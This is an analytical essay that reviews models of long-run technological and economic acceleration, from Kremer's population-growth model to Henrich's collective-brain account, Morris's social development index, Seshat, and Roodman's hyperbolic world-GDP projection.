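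Kremer and Jones explain much the same population record, but they make opposite assumptions about how population size affects discoveries per person. In a more general version of his model, Kremer found that research had to increase at least in proportion to population. With one set of plausible figures, research rose with population to the power of 6/5, so doubling the population would multiply progress by about 2.3, other things being equal. This agrees with Kuznets, who expected more discoveries per person in a larger population. Jones assumes fewer, so he adds better rewards for inventors to produce the same acceleration. Population figures alone can't show which is right.

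Population growth is still essential in Jones's account. Without the factor of 108 it contributed, the number of new ideas would have risen about a thousandfold instead of 110,000-fold. But Kremer's simple model assumes that changes in research productivity average out over long periods, and if Jones is right, they mostly went in one direction.

### The centuries before 1500

Kremer's result depends heavily on the modern centuries, so an obvious check is to leave them out. Javier Birchenall's preliminary draft *Population and Technology* (2007) does this and finds no hyperbolic growth in population figures that end in 1500. Growth up to 200 BC is consistent with a hyperbola, although Birchenall warns that much of the acceleration in the oldest estimates comes from the assumptions used to make them. After 200 BC, growth tended to slow. A curve fitted to all the figures before 1500 gives a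 world population of less than a billion in 2000.

Kremer had anticipated part of this. He blamed the weak results for the Middle Ages on the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, and pointed out that population grew by 0.073% a year between AD 1 and 1600, compared with 0.037% over the previous ten thousand years. But by his own figures, average population was more than ten times as large in the later period. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it should also have risen more than tenfold, but it only roughly doubled.

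Birchenall also questions the comparison of separated regions. Drawing on Jared Diamond, he notes that Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and that its east–west shape helped farming methods spread. Its lead over the Americas may be due as much to these advantages as to its population. He considers sub-Saharan Africa a fairer match for South and Central America. By one set of estimates, each had about 7 million people in 400 BC, but by 1500 the African population was 78 million and the American 39 million. The larger population should have put Africa ahead in technology, but Birchenall finds more large cities in the Americas, including Teotihuacan in Mexico, which was among the world's ten largest in AD 400.

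Cities are a poor measure of technology, however. African smiths were working iron long before 1500, while the peoples of the Americas did not smelt it. Birchenall also uses the high genetic diversity of Africans to argue that most people lived in Africa before farming began, although farming started later there than in the Near East, China or Mexico. He acknowledges that high diversity can also mean a population is old rather than large. His African evidence does not settle the question, and the slow growth between 200 BC and 1500 is a more serious problem for Kremer's argument.

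The published version of the challenge, *Population and development redux* (Birchenall 2016), goes further, using more data sources and statistical methods. Birchenall reports that the relationships found in modern data are completely reversed in pre-modern samples. The result for isolated populations also reverses once he allows for other relevant differences between them. He finds no clear support for Boserup's theory before the modern era either.

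This considerably weakens Kremer's claim that growth was proportional to population through most of history. It does less damage to his reasoning, which is that a larger population contains more potential inventors and one person's discovery can benefit everybody who hears of it. But the best statistical evidence that population size determined the pace of technological change comes from the last five centuries, when schooling, trade and science were also expanding.

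## How do knowledge and the means of sharing it drive change?

Kremer's and Jones's models assume that once one person has an idea, everyone who could use it has it too. They leave out what people must understand before they can improve a machine, and how they learn it. Joel Mokyr, the economic historian who doubts that coal started the Industrial Revolution, won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for studying both. Northwestern University's *Joel Mokyr wins Nobel Prize in economics* (2025) lists his three requirements for growth: useful knowledge, mechanical competence, and institutions that favour technological progress.

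Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds, which the Nobel Prize (2025) background article describes. Propositional knowledge systematically describes regularities in nature that show why something works. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do it, as in a recipe. Suppose a smith has a recipe that makes good steel from the ore of one mine. If the mine runs out and the next ore gives brittle steel, he can't work out from the recipe which step to change. If he also knows how carbon affects iron, he at least has an idea where to start. Practice helps theory as well. Engineers had been building steam engines for about a century before physicists began to explain how heat turns into motion, and the physicists learned a good deal from the engines.

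On Mokyr's account, people invented useful things throughout history, but improvement soon stalled because nobody knew why the inventions worked. Growth became continuous only when knowledge of why things work and knowledge of how to make them began to improve each other. People must therefore have easy access to what others know, because the person who understands gases is rarely the one who runs the furnace. Societies also need craftsmen who can build from drawings, and a culture that, as the Australian magazine Inside Story puts it, is open to spreading knowledge broadly and to the possibility that knowledge will change.

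Mokyr's theory may explain the factor of 245 that Jones attributed to better rewards for inventors. But nobody has a count of propositional knowledge by century, so economists can't fit the theory to a long series of data as Kremer did with his. The theory is better at explaining why growth lasted than at predicting when or where it would begin.

### Printing and the cost of access

Printing made it much easier to find out what other people knew, so it is a test of one part of this argument. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had presses by 1500 with otherwise similar cities that did not. The cities with early presses grew much faster between 1500 and 1600, although they had not grown faster before.

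Printers might still have picked cities with good prospects, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg developed his press around 1450. The few people who first knew the craft carried it outward from Mainz, so a nearby city was more likely to get an early press whatever its prospects. Economists call such a factor an instrument. If distance from Mainz affected later growth only through printing, any link between distance and growth must be due to the presses.

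That condition is hard to prove, since a city near Mainz was also near the trade of the Rhine and the early centres of the Reformation. The study also measures population growth, not growth in income or inventions. Cities of that period grew largely because people moved in, so some of the growth in printing cities may have been population lost elsewhere. The result is good evidence that presses made cities more attractive or productive, but it can't be used to estimate how much printing added to the growth of Europe as a whole.

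### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich started with the more basic problem of how a skill survives when every generation has to learn it again. His answer is the basis of the collective-brain account, in which a society's inventiveness depends on how many people it connects and how well they learn from one another.

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models a group of learners who all try to copy the most skilled person. Most end up less skilled than the person they copy, because watching somebody make a net doesn't reveal everything the maker knows. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

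Two numbers describe how hard a skill is to copy. The typical copier falls short of the expert by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results scatter. With the statistical distribution that Henrich chose, the best of N people stands on average β ln N above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy falls α − 0.577β below the best person, since a few lucky copies pull the average above the typical result. The change in the group's mean skill, z, from one generation to the next is the first amount minus the second:

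Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β)

For a skill with an α of 7 and a β of 1, the average copy falls 6.4 short of the original. In a group of 300, the best person is 5.7 above the mean, so average skill falls by 0.7 per generation. In a group of 1,000, the best person is 6.9 above the mean, so average skill rises by 0.5. The break-even group size depends only on the ratio of α to β. The table shows this size, calculated from Henrich's formula, for skills of increasing difficulty.

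| Difficulty of copying (α ÷ β) | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 230 |
| 7 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

When a group is too small to sustain a skill, its members gradually get worse at it until they settle for something easier to learn. Variation among learners helps, because when everyone makes the same mistakes, there is no better version to copy. N, the number of people who learn from one another, can be much larger than a village's population if the villagers often meet people from neighbouring villages.

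Population size matters much less in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. In Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology, whereas in Henrich's, each doubling of the population N adds a fixed amount, 0.69β, to the change in skill. Even if each unit of skill stood for a percentage improvement in technology, and population rose with technology as Malthus assumed, technology A would grow at a rate of the form A log A. This is Ord's example of growth that keeps speeding up without reaching a singularity. Henrich's model explains why small groups lose skills better than it explains why the world economy accelerated.

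### Did the Tasmanians lose their tools?

Kremer used Tasmania as an example of slow progress in a small, isolated population. Henrich made the stronger claim that Tasmanians lost skills their ancestors had. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappeared too, although one archaeologist thinks these came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Meanwhile, the stone tools became somewhat finer.

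Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, left out children and the old, and halved the rest because men and women did different work. That gives about 800 learners for any one skill, enough by his formula to sustain skills with a difficulty of up to 7.3. If the rising sea had cut the pool of learners from, say, 4,000 to 800, the Tasmanians would have lost skills with a difficulty between 7.3 and 8.9 but could have kept improving the easier ones.

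Some archaeologists had argued that Tasmanians gave up fishing or warm clothing because these weren't worth the effort in their climate. Henrich replied that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder place, had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothes and bark canoes with proper paddles. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with the mainland to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia with little outside contact, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

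Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the history and the model. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long afterwards, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mined ochre. If isolation had destroyed the hardest skills, they should have lost these before they stopped making bone points.

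Their main objection to the model is that foragers mostly learn from their parents, not from the most skilled person in the group. In simulations where everybody copies a parent, or copies whatever most people do, the link between population and skill disappears. They also point out that learners can make up for a shortage of experts by practising more. They collected eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes of complex toolkits. Two found the predicted link, one among ten fishing and farming peoples of Oceania and the other among 45 small food-producing societies. The other six did not, and most of those found a link with environmental risk instead.

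Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, Δz is multiplied by p. Skill then changes more slowly, but the break-even size stays the same unless p is zero. They cite evidence that foragers learn first from their parents and later from better hunters. They also say the six negative studies counted the wrong population, because a census of one language group is a poor measure of how many people share information when neighbouring groups mix.

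The reply is convincing on the modelling, because the models work even if people copy the successful only some of the time. The critics have the better case on Tasmania. Henrich and his co-authors deferred that question to a separate paper, and the absence of tools that Tasmanians never had isn't evidence that they lost any. The cross-cultural tests settle little. If only connected learners count, a test has to measure the connections between them before its result can support or weaken the theory. A logarithmic effect would also be hard to detect in a few dozen societies.

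### Groups in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of counting connected learners, because the researchers decide who can see whom. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment for which Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier recruited 366 male students in 2013. The students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They watched demonstrations of how to draw a simple arrowhead and a complex fishing net, then tried to copy or improve the designs. Larger groups made better designs and were more likely to keep both the arrowhead and the net.

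Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), Derex and his colleagues estimated that a player on his own would have an 80% chance of abandoning the net and drawing only arrowheads by the end. If players chose independently, both members of a pair would abandon the net 64% of the time, but all sixteen members of the largest groups would do so only 3% of the time. The number of groups that abandoned it was close to this prediction. Individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to draw nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Large groups therefore kept the net mainly because at least one member was likely to go on making it. This is enough to support Henrich's argument about loss, but it doesn't show that people learn better in larger groups.

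Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether larger groups improve more. According to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, learners who could watch five people did markedly better at tasks such as tying complex knots than learners who could watch one. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), people built paper planes over several experimental generations, and the smaller populations improved their flight distances most. In a computer experiment reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), groups produced the most complex innovations when information was easy to get and the population was large but only partly connected. A likely reason is that people who can all see the same leader tend to copy the same design, while separate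 groups develop different designs that can later be combined.

### New ideas from old ones

Another explanation for acceleration is that new ideas are combinations of old ones, so each new idea increases the number of possible combinations. If a single component counts as a combination, three components allow 7 combinations, ten allow 1,023, and twenty allow more than a million. In general, M components allow 2ᴹ − 1 combinations.

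Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, turned this into a model of growth. They assume that combinations of more components are less likely to succeed: the chance is proportional to a for a single component, a² for a pair, a³ for a triple and so on, with a between 0 and 1. Adding up all the possible combinations gives, for large M:

dM/dt = ν(1 + a)ᴹ

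Here ν sets the time scale. Each new component multiplies the rate of invention by 1 + a, so the wait for the next one shrinks by the same proportion every time. If a is 0.67, each wait is about 60% as long as the one before. The rate of invention therefore follows a hyperbola, as in the example of the shrinking doublings, even though the equation doesn't include the number of inventors.

The singularity depends on treating time as continuous. Bellina and colleagues show that if the same process runs in steps of fixed length, growth is still explosive but the number of components stays finite at every date. This agrees with Ord's point about loops whose cycles each take a minimum time.

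The match with historical data is less impressive than the mathematics. The value of 0.67 comes from a list of 27 "milestones" that runs from the birth of the Milky Way to the internet, and whoever draws up such a list chooses how many recent events to include. For world population, the model counts only pairs, on the grounds that reproduction takes two people, which gives Kremer's equation, dp/dt = kp². But a country with twice as many people has four times as many possible couples and only about twice as many births.

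American patents are a better test, because patent examiners label each one with codes for the technologies it uses. The number of patents rose exponentially with the number of codes, as the combinatorial model predicts. But until about 1980 the number of codes rose only linearly over time, so patents grew exponentially, not hyperbolically. Even when possible combinations multiply rapidly, the growth rate of invention need not rise if new components arrive at a steady pace. Somebody also has to try the combinations, and forty components allow more than a trillion, far more than there are people to test them. The number of researchers and their skill at choosing what to try can therefore still limit the pace of invention.

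### Connections as well as numbers

Population matters in all of these accounts, but each distinguishes the number of people alive from the number who can use one another's knowledge. Suppose ten million people live in a thousand isolated towns of 10,000, and count everyone as a learner. By Henrich's formula, each town can sustain skills with a difficulty of up to 9.8. Doubling every town's population raises the limit to 10.5, while connecting the towns raises it to 16.7.

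The last figure assumes that anybody can find and copy the best person among ten million. People in a village can do this with little more than looking around, but people in a country need books, schools, journals and cheap travel, which are what Mokyr means by low costs of access. Institutions can also shrink the pool of learners even when the population stays the same. If a guild punishes members who reveal its methods, its craft has only as many learners as the guild has members, however large the surrounding city grows.

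## Can the development of a society be expressed in one number?

Energy, city populations and literacy rates come in different units, so nobody can simply add them up. Ian Morris devised his social development index to combine them in a single score. Morris defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. He stresses that a high score doesn't make people smarter, worthier or happier.

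He wanted to find out when Western societies moved ahead of Eastern ones. The West, in his sense, began with the first farmers of southwest Asia and came to include Europe and the United States. The East began with the first farmers of China's Yellow and Yangzi valleys and came to include Japan. He scored only the most developed area on each side, at intervals from 14,000 BC to AD 2000.

### Four traits, 250 points each

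The index scores societies on four traits: energy capture, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. For each trait, the society with the highest value in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other society gets points in proportion. The highest possible total in 2000 is therefore 1,000, though later societies can exceed it. In 2000, the West scores about 906 and the East about 565.

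Morris measures organisation by the population of the largest city, which historians can estimate for most periods. Tokyo had 26.7 million people in 2000 and gets 250 points, so each point stands for 106,800 people. New York, with 16.7 million, gets 156 points, and ancient Rome, with about a million, gets 9.4. In his 2013 talk, Morris raised the objection that Lagos is huge but poorly organised. He replied that ancient Rome was dysfunctional too, but that no earlier society could have kept even a dysfunctional city of a million people going.

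Morris scores information technology in two steps. He first scores people's skills in reading, writing and arithmetic. Each 1% of adult men with full skills earns 0.5 points, with 0.25 for medium skills and 0.15 for basic ones. He adds a score for women, based on his estimate of how far their skills lagged behind men's. A society where every adult has full skills gets 100 points. He then multiplies the skills score by a figure for the speed and reach of the technology: 2.5 for American electronic media in 2000, 0.05 for Western electrical media in 1900, and 0.01 for everything before electricity. Japan in 1900 earned 30 points for skills, but its technology was still largely pre-electrical, so its final score is 0.3.

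The multipliers are Morris's rough judgements, and they affect the scores more than the literacy estimates do. The Western score rose 78-fold during the twentieth century, and the multiplier accounts for a factor of 50. He considered using Moore's law, by which the cost-effectiveness of computing doubles every 18 months, but thought it ridiculous that the technology of the first moon landing would then be too primitive to register. He gives the printing press no separate multiplier because he thinks it mainly made texts cheaper and more plentiful, which the literacy figures already reflect.

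### Why energy dominates the early scores

The table gives some of Morris's scores for the West, and his score for the East in 2000. The last column is calculated from them.

| Date | Energy capture | Organisation | War-making | Information technology | Total | Energy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 8.72 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 8.76 | almost 100% |
| AD 100 | 33.78 | 9.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.30 | 78% |
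| 1500 | 29.42 | 3.75 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 33.35 | 88% |
| 1800 | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 | 82% |
| 1900 | 100.25 | 61.80 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 170.24 | 59% |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 | 28% |
| 2000 (East) | 113.33 | 250.00 | 12.50 | 189.00 | 564.83 | 20% |

Before 1900, energy always makes up more than three-quarters of the Western score, although Morris gave it no extra weight. This is because he scores every society against the year 2000. Between 1800 and 2000, Western energy capture per person rose about sixfold, but war-making capacity rose 500-fold by his estimates, and information technology more than 800-fold. Both of these traits therefore score close to zero in earlier periods. The Roman Empire's military power adds 0.12 points to its score, as much as another 13,000 people in its largest city would add.

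The choice of base year can therefore change the date at which one region overtakes the other. On Morris's index, the East leads from 541 until 1773. If he had scored each trait against its highest value in 1900 instead, his estimates would give the West 138 points in 1700 and the East 129, and the West would have moved ahead in the seventeenth century.

Morris took equal weighting from the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who in 1956 saw no obvious reason to favour any one trait. Morris adds that even if there were a good reason, the same weights would be unlikely to suit all 16,000 years. He also argues that the traits overlap so much that any plausible set would give much the same result, and that energy alone produces similar curves. This is a fair defence of the long upward trend, but it doesn't settle when the West overtook the East, because traits with equal points in 2000 have very unequal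 influence in 1700.

The traits don't always go together, either. Morris describes a "nomad anomaly" in which steppe peoples such as the Mongols had few cities, little writing and fairly low energy capture, but for long periods could defeat almost any farming state. A single total would rank them well below empires they conquered.

Morris accepts that his scores are wrong and asks how wrong they could be without changing the main pattern. If he lowers every Western score by 10% and raises every Eastern one by 10%, the West leads for 56% of the time since the Ice Age, down from 92.5%. If he makes the opposite change, the East still leads for seven centuries. Changes of 20% would overturn his conclusions, but they would also put the Roman Empire within five points of industrial Japan in 1900, which he considers impossible. He concludes that his margin of error is probably below 10% and definitely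 below 20%.

This test covers errors that affect all the scores on one side equally. The score for a single date could still have a much larger error. For example, Smil's far lower estimate of Roman energy use would cut Rome's total by much more than 20%.

### The curve to 5,000 points

Morris then extended both curves at their twentieth-century rates of growth. They meet in 2103, at about 5,000 points. He jokes about how precise this prediction is, given that no one can check it in his lifetime.

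Morris calls the projection linear, but the scores can get near 5,000 points only if they keep growing by the same percentage each century. Adding the same number of points each century would take the West to only about 1,640 by 2100 and leave the East further behind than it is now. During the twentieth century, the Western score grew 5.3-fold and the Eastern score 7.9-fold. If they continue at those rates from his published figures, they meet at about 6,500 points around 2118.

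A more serious weakness of the method is that its forecast depends on whether one adds up the traits before or after extending the curves. If each trait continues at its own twentieth-century rate, the West reaches about 33,000 points by 2100, nearly all of them for weapons and information technology.

Morris says that reaching 5,000 points would mean four times as much change in a century as in all the time since the Ice Age. That is true if change is measured in points, but it would be a smaller change if measured in doublings. The Western score doubled almost eight times between 14,000 BC and 2000, and would need to double only two and a half more times to reach 5,000.

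Morris sees two possible futures in the projection. In one, technology transforms human life. Multiplying today's figures gives cities of 140 million people, but he said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that imagining a larger version of the present world misses the point. An Ice Age forager could grasp the idea of an economy 30 times as large, but could not have foreseen that it would require fields, permanent villages and kings, and would destroy the foraging way of life. Morris expects a change at least as deep, and thinks "the boundaries of humanity as we know it" will probably disappear within a century.

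The other possibility is collapse. The Western score fell by a third between AD 100 and 700. Morris finds the same five forces in every great collapse: mass migration, epidemics, failing states, a breakdown of trade that leads to famine, and climate change. He thinks all five could return this century, now that nuclear weapons exist. In 2013 he said he was confident of a richer and safer future, but the index can't justify that confidence because it measures how far scores rose and fell, not what caused the changes.

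### Letting the data set the weights

Morris assumed that one score could represent a whole society. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They built a database, Seshat: Global History Databank, with the help of historians and archaeologists. They divided the world into ten regions and in each chose one place where centralised states had appeared early, one where they had appeared late and one in between. For each place, they recorded at hundred-year intervals every society that occupied it, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900.

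The result covers 414 societies, from independent villages to empires. Its 51 variables include the number of people a society ruled, the number of ranks among its officials, and whether it had professional soldiers, written records or coins. Turchin and his colleagues combined these into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, and money.

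They then used principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that best captures the differences between cases. Suppose a researcher plots each society's population against its territory. If populous societies usually have large territories, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The line along the length of the cloud is the first principal component, and a society's position on that line conveys most of the information in the original two numbers. The method works the same way with nine characteristics. In Seshat, the best single scale captured 77% of the variation, compared with little more than a ninth (11%) if the nine characteristics had been unrelated.

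Turchin and his colleagues had expected to need two scales, one for size and hierarchy and another for things like writing and money. Instead, all nine characteristics contributed about equally to a single scale. To check whether the pattern held worldwide, they predicted each region's characteristics using what they had found in the other regions. A score of 1 meant the predictions were perfect, and 0 meant they were no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where they had eight societies to predict.

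The 77% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the societies differ so greatly in size. Similarly, height, shoe size and vocabulary all rise together among people aged 2 to 20, but tall adults don't know more words than short ones. Seshat's societies fall largely into two groups, big ones with most of the features and small ones with few. One scale can separate those groups very well but still be unreliable for ranking two empires.

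The analysis also assigns weights only to the features that researchers decide to record. Turchin and his colleagues acknowledge that the Aranda of Australia have intricate rules about who may marry whom, and that Turkana herders in East Africa have sophisticated norms for organising large raids, but neither the rules nor the norms raise a society's score. In response to the charge of bias, they argue that if they had favoured one cultural tradition, the features would fit together less well elsewhere, but the features fit together well in most regions.

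However, Seshat's records stop by 1900, so they don't support Morris's projection. Morris himself found that the traits diverged after industrialisation. During the twentieth century, Western energy capture grew 2.5-fold, while war-making capacity grew 50-fold.

### Size, records and war

Even before industry, different parts of a society developed at different paces. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) used Seshat to study the order in which they developed. Societies first grew mainly in scale. Past a certain size, they had to get better at processing information before they could grow much further. A chief can remember what twenty villages owe him, but he would need records to tax two thousand. Two societies with the same overall score may therefore have different prospects if one has outgrown its records and the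 other's could support a much larger state.

This sequence doesn't prove that better records caused the later growth. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* discusses the result alongside research that points to outside pressures, such as environmental risk, and argues that no single cause can explain such a complex trait.

In 2022, Turchin and another group of colleagues used Seshat to test the main proposed causes against one another. The best-fitting explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. On this account, states grew because farmers could feed more people and because small states were easy to conquer. Morris's index can't show whether military power drives development, because it counts military power as part of development.

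Few checks on these results use independent data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* reviews the use of mathematical models and data to study history. It lists eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, and six use Seshat data.

### The retracted paper on moralising gods

About 3,700 of the 21,000 entries in the 2018 study were blank because nobody knew the answer. Turchin and his colleagues filled the gaps with plausible values, did this many times, and analysed each version. Dropping every incomplete record would have removed nearly half their data and left a single observation from Australia and Oceania. They warned that treating "unknown" as "absent" tends to bias the results.

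A 2019 paper in *Nature* by Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and others concluded that gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become very large, typically with around a million people. If so, belief in such gods could not have helped societies grow to that size. Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that about 60% of the entries on these gods were unknown, mostly for smaller societies, and that the analysis had counted the unknowns as evidence that the gods were absent. When they used only the known entries, the gods appeared before the growth.

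Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021. They said a corrected analysis still supported their main conclusion, and later published a new study with more data. The critics had shown that the original evidence could not support the claim, but not that the gods came first.

The problem also affects other Seshat studies that depend on the order of events. A belief or a tax may exist for centuries before anyone writes it down. When a society adopts writing, many of its other features become visible to historians at about the same time, so they can look newer than they are.

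## Does the long record fit a single accelerating curve?

Morris and Turchin had to choose what to count when scoring a society. Gross world product avoids most of that choice by using prices to add up bread, cloth and haircuts in one unit. Roodman tried to fit one equation to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019, including the arrival of farming and factories. His series starts at $1.6 billion a year, or $400 for each of 4 million people, and ends at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars.

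### Growth that responds to size

The core of the model is the equation that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues applied to population in 1960:

dy/dt = s y¹⁺ᴮ

Here y is gross world product, s sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s yᴮ. A B of 0 gives exponential growth, any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, and a B of 1 gives Kremer's population equation. An economy growing at a rate g reaches infinity in 1/(Bg) years, which is 50 years if B is 0.5 and growth is 4% a year.

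Roodman then adds a term for depreciation, δy, with δ below zero, because buildings decay, people die and skills disappear. With this term, an economy below a certain size loses more than it gains from new investment and shrinks, while growth in a larger economy keeps speeding up.

He also adds chance. At every instant a random shock, such as an epidemic or a lucky invention, moves output up or down, and growth continues from wherever the shock leaves it. If B is 0.55 and a plague cuts output by a tenth, the growth rate falls by about 6% of its previous value, so the plague also delays everything that follows. The full equation is:

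dy = (s y¹⁺ᴮ + δy) dt + σ √(y × y¹⁺ᴮ) dW

The last term is the shock. dW is a random step, and σ sets how large the steps usually are.

### Why he borrows from finance

Share prices pose a similar problem because they move by random amounts from moment to moment, and each move starts from the last price. In the early 1970s, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton used a branch of calculus designed for such movements to work out what a stock option is worth. Roodman adapted a later model by John Cox, who built on their work.

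This kind of mathematics suits a record with very uneven gaps. The first two figures in the series are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart. Kremer's basic method attaches one random error to each period's growth rate, however long the period. Roodman builds up the uncertainty over any period from the shocks at every instant within it. When he tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, his estimates of B were typically off by about 0.05 and those from Kremer's method by about 0.14. The test favours his method, though, because he generated the histories with his own equation.

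Roodman borrowed the form of the shock term because it lets him calculate probabilities exactly, not because history suggested it. He acknowledges that the model may therefore misjudge how random economic history has been.

### The fit

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the world economy therefore raises its growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about 0.68 times as long. His estimate of depreciation is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the actual figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories, and a model with a constant average growth rate fits far worse.

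In Roodman's model, starting from the 2019 level of output, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10⁻⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that including random shocks would make infinite output only a possibility.

This number is tiny because world product in 2019 was about a million times the level below which losses outrun investment in the fitted equation. Ordinary bad luck has almost no chance of pushing world product back that far. But the calculation assumes the equation is right. The chance that it is wrong is far greater than one in 10⁶⁹, so the figure is almost useless for judging how likely an explosion is.

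The results also depend on which data go in. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his series.

| Data | B | Median date of infinity, from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
| From 1 million BC, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 10,000 BC, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
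| From 10,000 BC, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | almost none |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version. It begins after the evolution of language, which let people pass on ideas in a new way, and it leaves out the yearly ups and downs that tend to cancel out and might hide the long-run pattern. The first version awkwardly implies that a species that started where our ancestors did a million years ago would almost always have failed to take off. Roodman offers two possible explanations. One is that humans were lucky, and only a lucky species would be around to study the question. The other is that the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

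Errors in the ancient figures affect the date less than how Roodman treats the data since 1950. When he cut the oldest figures in his preferred series to about 37% of their original size, with smaller cuts for later ones, the median date moved to 2050. When he raised them by the corresponding factors, it moved to 2043. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 moved the date by 26 years.

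Population alone gives almost the same B, 0.56, but a median date of 2175, presumably because families have become smaller. The model works poorly for income per person. When it is fitted to world income per person from 10,000 BC onward, the median simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BC.

### From 2060 to 2047

A rough calculation shows what a B of 0.55 implies. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which took 19 years. If each doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the last, the next ones go like this:

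| World product compared with 2019 | Years for this doubling | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 13.0 | 2032 |
| 4 times | 8.9 | 2041 |
| 8 times | 6.1 | 2047 |
| 16 times | 4.1 | 2051 |
| 32 times | 2.8 | 2054 |
| no finite value | – | 2060 |

The remaining doublings take about 41 years in total, so they end near 2060. Roodman's date is 13 years earlier because his model starts from the faster pace that the whole record implies for an economy of today's size, while this calculation starts from the actual pace of recent growth.

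Roodman's estimates imply that an economy of $73.6 trillion should grow by about 7% a year, but actual growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged about 3.7%. In his equation, growth depends on the economy's current size and on new random shocks, but not on its recent growth rate. The model therefore treats the slow growth since 1960 as a run of negative shocks and projects a return to the curve in 2020. Starting from 7% growth, output on that curve reaches infinity in about 25 years, or 28 when random shocks are included.

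If the world economy were on a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, it should grow by 8% to 9% in 2026, whereas the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1%. One slow stretch can't refute a model that includes chance, but this one has lasted since around 1960.

Roodman found the same weakness with a stricter test. He fitted the model only to the data before a given date, then simulated what might come next. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. All four figures from 1990 onward were low. If the shocks were independent, high and low results would be mixed together. The equation captures the long upward bend but not the sudden speed-up of the nineteenth century or the steadier growth of recent decades. People disagree about whether these departures are large chance deviations from one curve or signs of separate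 jumps, and the poor quality of the early data makes that hard to settle.

### The date keeps moving

If the curve were a reliable guide, more data should make the date at which it reaches infinity more precise without pushing it steadily later. Using his preferred series only up to 2000, Roodman gets a median date of 2031. With data up to 2019, he gets 2047, so the date was only three years closer after 19 years.

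The doubling calculation can be repeated for earlier years, using the world product figures in Roodman's series and keeping B at 0.55.

| Last year of data | Time taken by the latest doubling | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 33 years | 1985 |
| 1940 | 32 years | 2008 |
| 1970 | 15 years | 2002 |
| 2000 | 23 years | 2049 |
| 2019 | 19 years | 2060 |

Three of the five dates have already passed. This shortcut is cruder than Roodman's method, since a depression or a postwar boom can distort a single doubling. But refitting the full model gives a similar result for recent decades. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that fits made with data up to various years of the twentieth century predict that world GDP will become infinite in the first half of the twenty-first. Over the last few decades, the predicted date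 has kept moving later.

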